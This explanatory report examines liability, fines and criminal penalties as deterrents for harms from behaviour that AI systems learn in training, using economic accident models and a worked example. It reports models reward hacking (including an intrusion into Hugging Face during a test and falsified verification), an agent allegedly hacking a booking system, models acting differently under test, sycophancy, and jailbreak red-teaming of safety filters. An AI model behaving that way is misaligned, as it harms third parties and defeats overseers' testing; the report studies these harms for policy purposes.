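# Liability and Penalties as Deterrents for Harmful Behaviour That AI Systems Learn in Training

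## How AI systems acquire behaviour, and whom the law can hold responsible

Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. Courts impose it on drivers, doctors and manufacturers, partly to compensate victims and partly to deter, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Regulators' fines and criminal penalties also deter. Lawyers, economists and legislators now debate how well these tools work on developers of artificial intelligence (AI). These developers train a system and then study what it does, whereas most manufacturers design their products' behaviour piece by piece. The results of training can surprise the developers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) attributes the intrusion to the pursuit of a higher test score.

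A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and its deployer is whoever uses it in a product or for a task. The same company is often both.

### From text to tendencies

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares it to a vending machine, which releases a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A modern spam filter instead derives its own rules from examples of spam and ordinary mail. When a conventional program goes wrong, an engineer can hope to find the faulty code. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame* explains that an engineer who looks inside a trained system finds mostly enormous tables of numbers.

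ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems use trained models, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how companies make them. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and its weights are the numbers that determine which output each input produces. In the first stage, pre-training, engineers set the weights more or less at random and feed in a piece of text with the next word missing, such as "The cat sat on a". A learning algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next word ("mat") and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, until the predictions become reliable. Engineers choose the text and the broad architecture, but the algorithm sets the weights during training.

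A pre-trained model can do little except continue a text. Developers turn it into an assistant by further training. In supervised fine-tuning, annotators write examples of good answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. These examples are expensive, so developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses by trial and error, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a second model that imitates human judgements of quality (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). Ramakrishnan credits the automatic variety with most of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. It also has a side effect that matters for liability. *How to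 Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that extensive training of this sort makes a model inclined, as well as able, to pursue objectives, because it rewards persistence and the search for another route when one fails. Developers then connect such models to web browsers, files and accounts and use them as agents, which carry out plans with little supervision.

The developer supplies examples and scores, and the algorithm finds weights that do well on them. No one enters a rule of conduct into the weights at any stage. Different sets of weights may do equally well on the training examples but produce different conduct elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating in the living room. The puppy may learn not to urinate anywhere in the house, or only not to do so in that room. A learned disposition is a tendency that a model acquires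 through this kind of training.

A harmless case shows how training can instil a behaviour that the developer did not intend. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of those mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI eventually switched the personality off and removed the reward. The company could correct the habit once it understood the cause, but by then the habit had persisted across several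 generations of models. A readiness to conceal a failed task would be far harder to spot than a quirk of vocabulary.

More troubling habits can arise in the same way. One is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, such as by cheating on a test. For a 2026 report that Ramakrishnan cites, the evaluation group METR asked leading developers what they had seen in their own models. The behaviours they reported included evading constraints and falsifying verification. METR inferred that training incentives caused them.

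A developer therefore has more control over how often a model behaves in a certain way than over what it does in any single response. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose manufacturer shaped the odds but did not choose any particular throw. Even rare behaviours matter at the scale of these products. Hilbert puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 20 billion messages a week, so a behaviour that appeared in one message per million would appear about 20,000 times a week, and a test of a few thousand messages would probably miss it.

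Scholars disagree about what this means for responsibility. Hilbert holds that harmful output can always be traced back to human intention, because a person always chose the objective, the data and the setting, and that responsibility should vary with how specific and foreseeable each choice was. Arbel and colleagues stress instead that a model's goals emerge from a mixture of training, prompts and stored memories that no human fully controls. Both accounts describe much the same engineering. Hilbert's argument seems sound as a way to identify a defendant, but it does not show whether that defendant could have prevented the harm, which matters a good deal for deterrence.

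### What a developer can adjust

A developer's means of control follow roughly the order in which it builds and sells a model. The first is the choice of training data, which affects what the model knows and which kinds of writing it can imitate. This choice gives only coarse control, because nobody can read the whole corpus, part of which now consists of text that other models generated, and because much of an agent's behaviour develops later, during reinforcement learning.

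Training rewards act on tendencies more directly. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to give advice on making weapons, even in reply to requests its trainers didn't foresee. But it isn't guaranteed to work in situations unlike the training examples, and the goblins show that a reward can also teach something its designers didn't intend. Ramakrishnan adds that these protections may weaken during a long interaction, and that anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training.

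Developers can direct a model's behaviour without retraining it by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request and that deployers can often adapt. Developers also write longer documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, to shape what their models tend to do. Written rules cover only the conduct that somebody thought to describe, and LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that they will always be incomplete. Models also don't follow instructions as reliably as a conventional program executes its code, because compliance is itself a learned disposition that is stronger in some situations than in others.

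A filter is a separate program, often itself a trained model, that screens the requests a model receives and the answers it gives. It can block a dangerous answer however strongly the model tends to give it, but it lets through whatever it does not recognise as dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute, in a report that Ramakrishnan quotes, found weaknesses in every system it tested, although the best safeguards took more time and skill to defeat. Because any one safeguard can fail, developers combine several, a strategy that the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

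Limiting access to a model reduces the opportunities for harm without changing the model's tendencies. A developer can ask for proof of age or profession, withhold a capability from the public, or release a model in stages. Anthropic gave one powerful recent model to a restricted group, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. However, restrictions on customers do not limit use inside the company, and leading developers use their most powerful models to speed up their own research.

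The last resort is to withdraw the model. Withdrawal ends both the model's future harms and its benefits, and it works only while the developer holds the sole copy. A developer that publishes the weights (an open-source or open-weight release) cannot recall them, and anyone with modest skill can remove the safeguards.

Developers can use testing to find where the other measures are needed, though testing does not itself change a model's behaviour. Testing has become less dependable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A dangerous behaviour may therefore not appear until after release.

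In this report, suppressible conduct means harmful conduct that the developer can make less frequent by training, filtering, testing or restricting the system, without withdrawing it from use. Unsuppressible conduct is the harmful conduct that remains at a given time after the developer has taken every such step. Only experiments on particular behaviours can show how much of it there is.

### Torts, fines and crimes

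A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. In the United States, tort law comes mainly from judges' decisions, and each state has its own version. Tort law is unusually broad. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and that this duty extends to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. AI developers therefore had this duty before any legislature had passed a law about AI. Protection against purely financial or emotional injury is narrower.

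Van der Merwe and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the rules differ. A user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted.

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the loss. The court would look at what the developer knew, what experts recommend and what other firms do, since departing from the industry's safety practices counts heavily against a defendant. A developer that had tested for this kind of conduct and installed sensible safeguards would probably owe nothing, and the account holders would have to seek compensation from someone else. A court would also usually reject the claim if the loss was unforeseeable.

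Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is in the community. They are slow to extend the rule to other activities.

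Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from a defective product. It combines strict liability with standards closer to negligence, though people often describe it simply as strict. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, however careful the factory was. A flaw shared by every bottle, such as glass that is too thin, is a design defect. According to *How Should AI Liability Work*, the standard for design defects moved closer to negligence after 1998, when the American Law Institute, which publishes guidance for judges, recommended that courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

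Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and liability for careless conduct (negligence) as a core dispute about AI agents. Existing law leans towards negligence. Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

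A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which make up for the loss. A court may add punitive damages to punish or deter, but normally only if the defendant's conduct was much worse than careless. Hilbert reports that in a recent case about the design of Instagram and YouTube, a jury awarded both kinds after finding that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Fines and criminal penalties differ from damages in who brings the case and what they must prove.

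| Measure | Who brings the case | What that party must usually prove | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The victim | Harm, its cause, and (except under strict liability) carelessness or a defect | The victim |
| Punitive damages | The victim | The same, plus malice, recklessness or similar misconduct | Usually the victim |
| Regulator's fine | A public agency | Breach of a rule, often without any harm | The state |
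| Criminal penalty | A prosecutor | A criminal offence, usually with a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | The state, where the penalty is a fine |

A regulator can act before anyone is injured, provided the company has broken an existing rule. Criminal law is for conduct that society considers morally blameworthy, according to a Just Security guide for practitioners. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can support an order to withdraw a model or withhold a capability.

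All four measures fall on people and companies. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer cannot sue the agent, because it owns nothing and has no standing in court. The possible defendants are the user, the firm that supplied the agent and the developer of the underlying model. Corporations are also artificial persons, but *Law-Following AI* observes that the law regulates them through the people who act for them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) judges the sanctions that discipline human agents, such as financial penalties, the loss of a licence and criminal liability, very difficult to apply to AI agents.

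A company also cannot easily shift the blame onto its software. In *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) told the US Senate that "The model did it" was an untenable defence. California has since barred defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

Arbel and colleagues would go further and let the law act on AI systems themselves. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, which a court could take away. Agents that needed these resources for their goals would then have a reason to avoid harmful conduct, even where no human was well placed to stop them. This is still only a proposal, and it depends on agents having goals stable enough for the loss of resources to matter to them. For now, the closest thing to punishment that a model undergoes is a low score in training,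 which the developer assigns rather than a court. A court's judgment or a regulator's fine changes a model's behaviour only if somebody responds by retraining the model, adding a filter, restricting access or taking the model out of use, and a company can pay without doing any of these.

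## How the prospect of paying changes what a developer does

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes can spend money to prevent it, pay the victims, or give up the activity. The economic theory of accident law assumes that the company will choose whichever costs it least. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) used that assumption to compare the two main liability rules. Either rule can make a company equally careful, but only strict liability also gives the company a reason to do less of an activity that stays dangerous even when done carefully.

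### Care level and activity level

A driver can reduce the risk to pedestrians by driving more slowly or by driving less. Shavell calls the first choice the level of care and the second the level of activity. An AI developer's care includes what it spends on safety training, filters and testing. Its activity is the amount of use it allows, which falls to zero if it withdraws the model.

Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause, so a 1 per cent chance of a $1m loss is an expected harm of $10,000. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the loss. Society bears both the spending and the losses, so the best level of care, x*, is the one that minimises

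x + p(x)h

Each extra dollar spent on care usually prevents less harm than the one before, so spending should stop where another dollar would prevent only a dollar's worth of expected harm. Some accidents that more spending could have prevented will still happen.

Under strict liability, the company's own costs are x + p(x)h, the same as society's, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, suppose the court correctly sets the required care at x*. A company that spends x* then owes nothing when accidents happen, while a company that spends less bears the full x + p(x)h, which is never lower than x* + p(x*)h. Meeting the standard is cheaper, so the company again spends x*.

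Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect the amount of activity. Let z be the number of times the company carries out the activity and b(z) the benefit it gets. Society's net gain is b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). Under strict liability this is also the company's profit, so the company stops expanding when another unit would cost more, including harm, than it brings in. Under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for the harm that remains despite its care, so it maximises b(z) − zx* and does too much. Shavell's example is a motorist who goes for a drive on a whim. Motorists who drive carefully don't have to pay for accidents, though each extra mile still puts pedestrians at some risk. With taxis, fares that leave out the cost of accidents are too low, so people take too many rides.

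Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as a kind of carelessness, but they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce, and Shavell doubts that they know enough to do that. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that after an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all.

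Strict liability also has a weakness when victims can reduce the risk by staying away. People who are certain of compensation have less reason to avoid danger, and Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and losses can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity. Strict liability therefore works best where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victims are going about their ordinary lives. Shavell thinks this helps to explain why the law applies it to explosives and wild animals. The theory does not explain why negligence governs most other accidents, so Shavell looks to considerations such as administrative simplicity and the cost of extra lawsuits.

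Liability also matters more for some victims than for others. Customers who know how risky each product is will pay less for the dangerous ones, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, conclude that liability then adds nothing to the seller's incentives. But few customers know how risky each product is. In one of Shavell's examples, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. A restaurant with better hygiene could not charge more for its meals, so without liability no restaurant would pay for it. Chatbot users are probably in a similar position. People who aren't customers are even worse off if an agent empties their bank accounts, because they never had a chance to choose a safer developer.

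### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A system causes N(x) harms a year, each of which costs its victim $1m, and x is the developer's yearly safety spending in millions of dollars:

N(x) = 4 + 36 × 2^(−x/5)

With no safety spending there are 40 harms, four of which no amount of spending can prevent. Each $5m spent on safety halves the number of other harms, from 36 to 18 and then to 9.

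Without liability the developer has no financial reason to spend anything, and all 40 harms occur. If it pays for each harm, it minimises x + N(x). The first million dollars prevents between four and five harms, and each later million prevents fewer. The developer stops where the next million would prevent only one, which is where

(36 × ln 2 / 5) × 2^(−x/5) = 1

The solution is about $11.6m, which leaves about 11.2 harms. Four of them cannot be suppressed, and preventing the other 7.2 would cost more than the harm they do.

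If the developer has to pay double for each harm, it spends about $16.6m and about 7.6 harms remain. The extra $5m prevents only $3.6m of harm, so society as a whole is worse off. Having to pay tenfold would raise spending to about $28.2m and leave 4.7 harms. No penalty brings the number of harms below four while the system runs.

| Rule, if the system stays in use | Safety spending ($m) | Harms a year | Developer's total cost ($m) | Spending plus harm ($m) |
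|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Developer pays for half the harms | 6.6 | 18.4 | 15.8 | 25.0 |
| Developer pays for every harm | 11.6 | 11.2 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Developer pays double for every harm | 16.6 | 7.6 | 31.8 | 24.2 |
| Negligence, with due care at $11.6m | 11.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 22.8 |

Now suppose the system earns $20m a year before these costs. Under strict liability, even the cheapest combination of safety spending and damages comes to about $22.8m. The developer would lose $2.8m a year, so it withdraws the system and all the harms stop, including the four that no safeguard could prevent. Under negligence, the developer spends $11.6m on safety and keeps the system running at a profit of $8.4m. It owes nothing for the remaining harms, so the victims bear that $11.2m themselves.

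Withdrawal is the right result if the $20m is the system's whole benefit to society, because the system then costs $2.8m more than it is worth. But customers may value the system at more than they pay for it, and people who are not customers may benefit too. If these benefits beyond the developer's income exceed about $2.8m a year, withdrawal destroys more value than it saves, and a negligence rule gives the better outcome. Strict liability makes the developer pay for other people's losses without letting it collect their gains, which also matters in the legal debate over the rule.

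Suppose that research costing $1m a year could eliminate the four remaining harms. A developer under strict liability would save $4m in damages, and its total cost would fall to about $19.8m, just low enough to keep the system in use. Under negligence, it already owes nothing for those harms, so the research would save it nothing. Shavell made the general point in 1980 that a firm will invest too little in research into safety technology if the standard of due care doesn't cover that research. For learned behaviour, this underinvestment may matter more than the effect on activity, because suppressing much of what developers cannot suppress today will require methods that nobody has found yet.

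### Harms for which nobody pays

Many harms never lead to a payment. The victim may not know who caused the loss, may be unable to prove it, or may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble. Let q be the chance that the injurer has to pay for a harm, and d the damages when it does. The injurer then expects to pay q × d for each harm. For that to equal the harm itself,

q × d = h, so d = h/q

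Damages should therefore equal the harm divided by the chance of paying. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the example of a one-in-four chance of punishment, which calls for a penalty of four times the harm. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

In the worked example, a developer that pays ordinary damages for only half of its harms spends $6.6m on safety, and 18.4 harms still occur. Its total cost is $15.8m, so it also keeps running a system that costs society more than the $20m it earns. Double damages correct both decisions by restoring the incentive to spend $11.6m and making the system unprofitable again. If the developer pays for every harm, double damages are wasteful. If the chance of paying falls to one in five and damages stay at $1m per harm, the developer spends nothing on safety.

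Negligence deters more reliably when developers escape liability for some harms, at least if courts judge care accurately. A developer that met the $11.6m standard would owe nothing, while one that fell short would have costs of at least $15.8m even if it paid for only half its harms, so it would still choose to comply. Shavell notes in the 2005 survey that damages under negligence can be somewhat below the harm and still produce proper care, because a company faces the threat of liability all at once when it drops below the standard.

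Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They would impose them on a firm that dumps toxic waste at night but not on one that causes harm in plain view. They make an exception where the law needs to take away the gains from a malicious act. American law instead weighs how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. The two approaches could give opposite results for AI. On Polinsky and Shavell's view, a developer whose agent did something shocking but left a complete record might owe only ordinary damages, while a developer whose model caused small, untraceable losses would owe a multiple of ordinary damages even without malice.

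Constitutional law limits how far American courts could apply the multiplier. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, an approach that Calandrillo (2010) calls misguided. If only one harm in twenty leads to payment, and the developer then pays total damages of ten times the harm, it pays on average for half of the harm it causes. In the worked example, that would again leave 18.4 harms a year.

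Some evidence also suggests that punitive damages deter little in practice. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* compared American states that allow them with states that don't, using accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. This is evidence against punitive damages as courts have awarded them, which the study describes as random penalties. It is weaker evidence against a multiplier tied to the chance of escaping liability, because the courts weren't applying one. A comparison between states could also miss an effect on companies that sell nationwide, since they face punitive damages in some states even if their home state doesn't allow them.

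A larger award deters harm only if victims find it worth suing for. In an example from Shavell's 2005 survey, a victim has lost $100 and a lawsuit would cost $200, so the victim does not sue. But if the injurer had expected a suit, it would have spent $1 on a precaution that cut the chance of the accident from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected costs, including litigation, would have fallen from $100 to about $4. The victim has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to sue, because it goes to other people. A widely used AI system could easily cause harms of this kind, with a small loss to each of many people.

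### Where learned behaviour departs from the model

The worked example assumes that the developer knows its harm curve, can pay whatever it owes, and faces a claim for every harm. It also assumes that the developer both pays for the harm and decides how much to spend on safety.

The assumption that people who are harmed will bring claims often fails. The Australian gym customer who lost a place to someone else's AI agent might easily have taken it for a booking error. The multiplier solves this in principle, but somebody has to estimate q, the chance of detection, which must differ greatly between a public intrusion into another company's systems and bad advice in a private conversation. Damages also add no further deterrence once they exceed everything the developer owns.

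Assigning liability to the right company is harder when one company trains the model and another sells the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a model provider that charges downstream companies for access and bargains with them over fees and safety spending. Making the provider liable raises safety investment directly but also lowers it indirectly, and which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety-related costs. In one case, the provider passes its liability on through higher fees, so neither investment nor profits change, though victims may still receive compensation.

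Developers also lack moment-to-moment control over a model, because they shape its tendencies without choosing each response. Shavell's 2005 survey discusses a similar problem for drivers, who can control their general habit of attention but not a sneeze that makes the car swerve. A court usually sees the swerve more clearly than the habit. Under negligence, such drivers tend to take more care than is worthwhile, to leave a margin for bad luck, and sometimes still lose in court. Developers are in much the same position. But Shavell also shows that the negligence rule leaves out any precaution that courts cannot observe. Developers are therefore likely to spend too much on safeguards that look good in court and too little on those that are hard to demonstrate, such as careful choices about training rewards. Strict liability avoids this distortion because the court only has to establish the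 harm and its cause.

The assumption that the developer knows the curve fails most seriously. Weil argues that liability works well amid disagreement about AI risk because it charges for harm that has happened and does not require regulators to agree on the danger beforehand. This is an advantage over detailed regulation, but the developer must still guess how much to spend before the claims arrive. In the worked example, a developer that believes its system is half as harmful as it is will spend $6.6m, just as if half the harms had escaped liability. It would expect about nine claims a year and receive about eighteen, which should soon correct the mistake. The developer gets no such correction when a behaviour causes one enormous loss in twenty years. Even for common harms, the corrected estimate may not stay accurate, because each new model has a different curve and last year's claims are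 only a rough guide to it.

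## Which learned behaviours a developer can suppress

In the worked example, four harms a year remained however much the developer spent on safety. The developer of a real model does not know that number in advance and has to find out by experiment which behaviours training and filtering can reduce, by how much, and at what cost. The results so far vary widely between behaviours. Filters stop most attempts to extract instructions for making weapons, but nobody has a dependable way to show that a model that has stopped deceiving its testers has also stopped deceiving its users.

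### Four tests

To suppress a behaviour, a developer needs someone to have described it, before it does harm, precisely enough to look for. The developer must also be able to recognise the behaviour when it happens, in a test or in use, and have a method that makes it rarer, either by training the model differently or by blocking its output from outside. Finally, the developer needs evidence that the behaviour has stopped in real use, not only in tests.

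A behaviour can pass some of these tests and fail others. OpenAI did not foresee that its models would keep mentioning goblins, but a word count was enough to detect the habit. OpenAI then removed the reward that caused it, and another word count could confirm the result.

Developers can rarely suppress every harmful behaviour a model learns. In principle, a behaviour is unsuppressible if it survives every available measure, but no developer takes every measure, because each one costs money or makes the product less useful. A model that refused nearly every request, for example, would do little harm but would be almost useless. Outsiders who see the remaining harms usually cannot tell which ones the developer could have prevented by spending more or accepting a less useful product. The range of behaviours a developer can suppress also changes over time, since a safeguard that is too expensive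 one year may be affordable the next.

Confirmation is usually the hardest of the four. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, which at ChatGPT's scale could still mean nearly 20 million failures a week. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful because models can often tell the two apart. Training against a behaviour can also teach a model to hide it.

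### Forbidden content

Giving instructions for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is the easiest behaviour to suppress, because a developer can write down in advance what it wants to withhold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built from such a list. The list, called a constitution, sets out in plain English which topics are permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and which are prohibited, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model to generate many sample requests and answers from the list, then trained two filters on them. One filter checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through.

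Anthropic invited 405 people to break an early version of its filters and offered them up to $15,000. They were given ten forbidden questions and asked to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting past the safeguards on nearly any question in the field. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But this version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Its successor refused over 95 per cent of attempted jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without filters. It increased the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

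A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in a system of the earlier design, including four methods that worked on every target question. Anthropic's replacement evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. A screen that needs very little computing power, since it reuses calculations the model has already made, checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more thorough filter. The finished system flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design. No tester found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some in a slightly earlier version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

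Protection therefore improved between 2025 and 2026 while its cost fell sharply. A developer could have called such filters too expensive in early 2025, but that excuse would have been weaker a year later. Any confirmation that a filter works is provisional, because one that has withstood every known attack may fail against the next. A new model can also be less resistant than the last. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for those two models, released in November 2026, where the company reports that it had to adjust what they refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

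### A theorem about rare behaviour

Filters work from outside the model. In 2023, when researchers were mostly studying how to make the model itself behave, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that this approach has a limit. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

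P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved source before the user has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. The user's text then shifts the weights, because the model adapts its output to whatever it has just read. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, and the two sources write differently enough, some input exists that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋. An input of this many sentences is enough:

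(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how different the two sources are, and ε is how far the model's conduct may still fall short of the worst case. The important feature is that α appears only inside a logarithm. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore lengthens the input by just 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for the behaviours they examined in Meta's Llama models, so the thousandfold improvement would add between a third of a sentence and about one and a half. Standing instructions from the developer raise the required length roughly in proportion to their own. Generating n answers and showing the user only the best one adds a mere log(n)/β.

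The result assumes that a model divides neatly into two sources. Real models don't, so Wolf and colleagues had to use separately trained models as stand-ins when they tested it. The result covers a model whose weights stay fixed and whose output goes straight to the user, and it concerns people who set out to provoke the model. A behaviour that needs deliberate provocation may rarely affect ordinary users, which matters when a court asks who caused a harm.

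Later work has shown that developers can still make progress despite this limit. The theorem does not cover the filters of 2025 and 2026, which stop much of what a determined user can still get a model to write. *Fundamental Limitations* itself recommended controls that act while the model is running. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest score for good behaviour that training can achieve for a given amount of change from the model's original state. In experiments on safety and on summarising text, the simple method of generating several answers and keeping the best came close to that maximum. However, the calculation assumes an ideal measure of good behaviour, which no developer has. If the calculation is right, developers have more room to improve scoring and outside controls than to find cleverer ways of training towards the same score.

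### False statements

A filter can recognise a recipe for nerve gas but not a false sentence about a person, which looks just like a true one. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 produced a false claim that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had only written articles about them. The next version, ChatGPT 4.0, did not repeat the claim.

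Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pre-training produces such errors (which the field calls hallucinations) even if every sentence in the training data is true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also do the judging: it accepts a sentence if the probability is above a threshold. Its mistakes as a judge then set a minimum for its mistakes as a writer:

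error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about half a per cent. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. The remaining term, the misjudgement rate, must be high for facts that follow no pattern and that the model has never seen.

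The training data gives an estimate of how many such facts there are. If many facts appear exactly once, many others have probably not appeared at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. More data may not fix this. *Innovation* (2026), which adds new lower bounds, notes that an earlier version of this result weakens for very large bodies of text. It also notes that the amount of text does not matter under a further assumption about how probable the different facts are.

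A program that answers from a table and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. It escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated, meaning that it does not reproduce the patterns of its training text. False statements are therefore inevitable only for a pre-trained model that imitates its training data well, and later training can move the model away from imitation. In practice, asking a model to be cautious is not enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

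"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of confident false answers to the way developers grade their models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points for guessing and nothing for abstaining, so training for high scores encourages it to guess. The paper proposes telling the model that each wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before it answers. With t at 90 per cent, the penalty is nine points and the same guess has an expected score of 0.6 − (0.4 × 9), or −3, so the model does better to abstain.

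A developer can reduce false statements a good deal if it accepts a model that answers fewer questions. It can also make the model look up documents before it replies, or restrict it to quoting them. Henderson and colleagues find none of these options perfect. A filter outside the model blocks only falsehoods that somebody has already reported, as with the name filters that followed defamation complaints. Testers can easily check whether false statements about well-known facts have fallen, because they have an answer key. They can check this less well for obscure people, who are least likely to appear in a test and about whom models are most likely to guess.

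### Excessive agreement with users

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) observes that developers train models to produce work that human evaluators prefer, and that models therefore tend to agree with their users. Researchers had documented this tendency, known as sycophancy, by 2023, but it still took OpenAI by surprise in 2025. On 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their anger and doubts, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

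OpenAI attributes the episode to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it in a small trial liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

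OpenAI failed to detect a foreseeable behaviour, but could reverse it within days because it still had the previous version. Training then reduced the behaviour further. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts it had written to provoke them.

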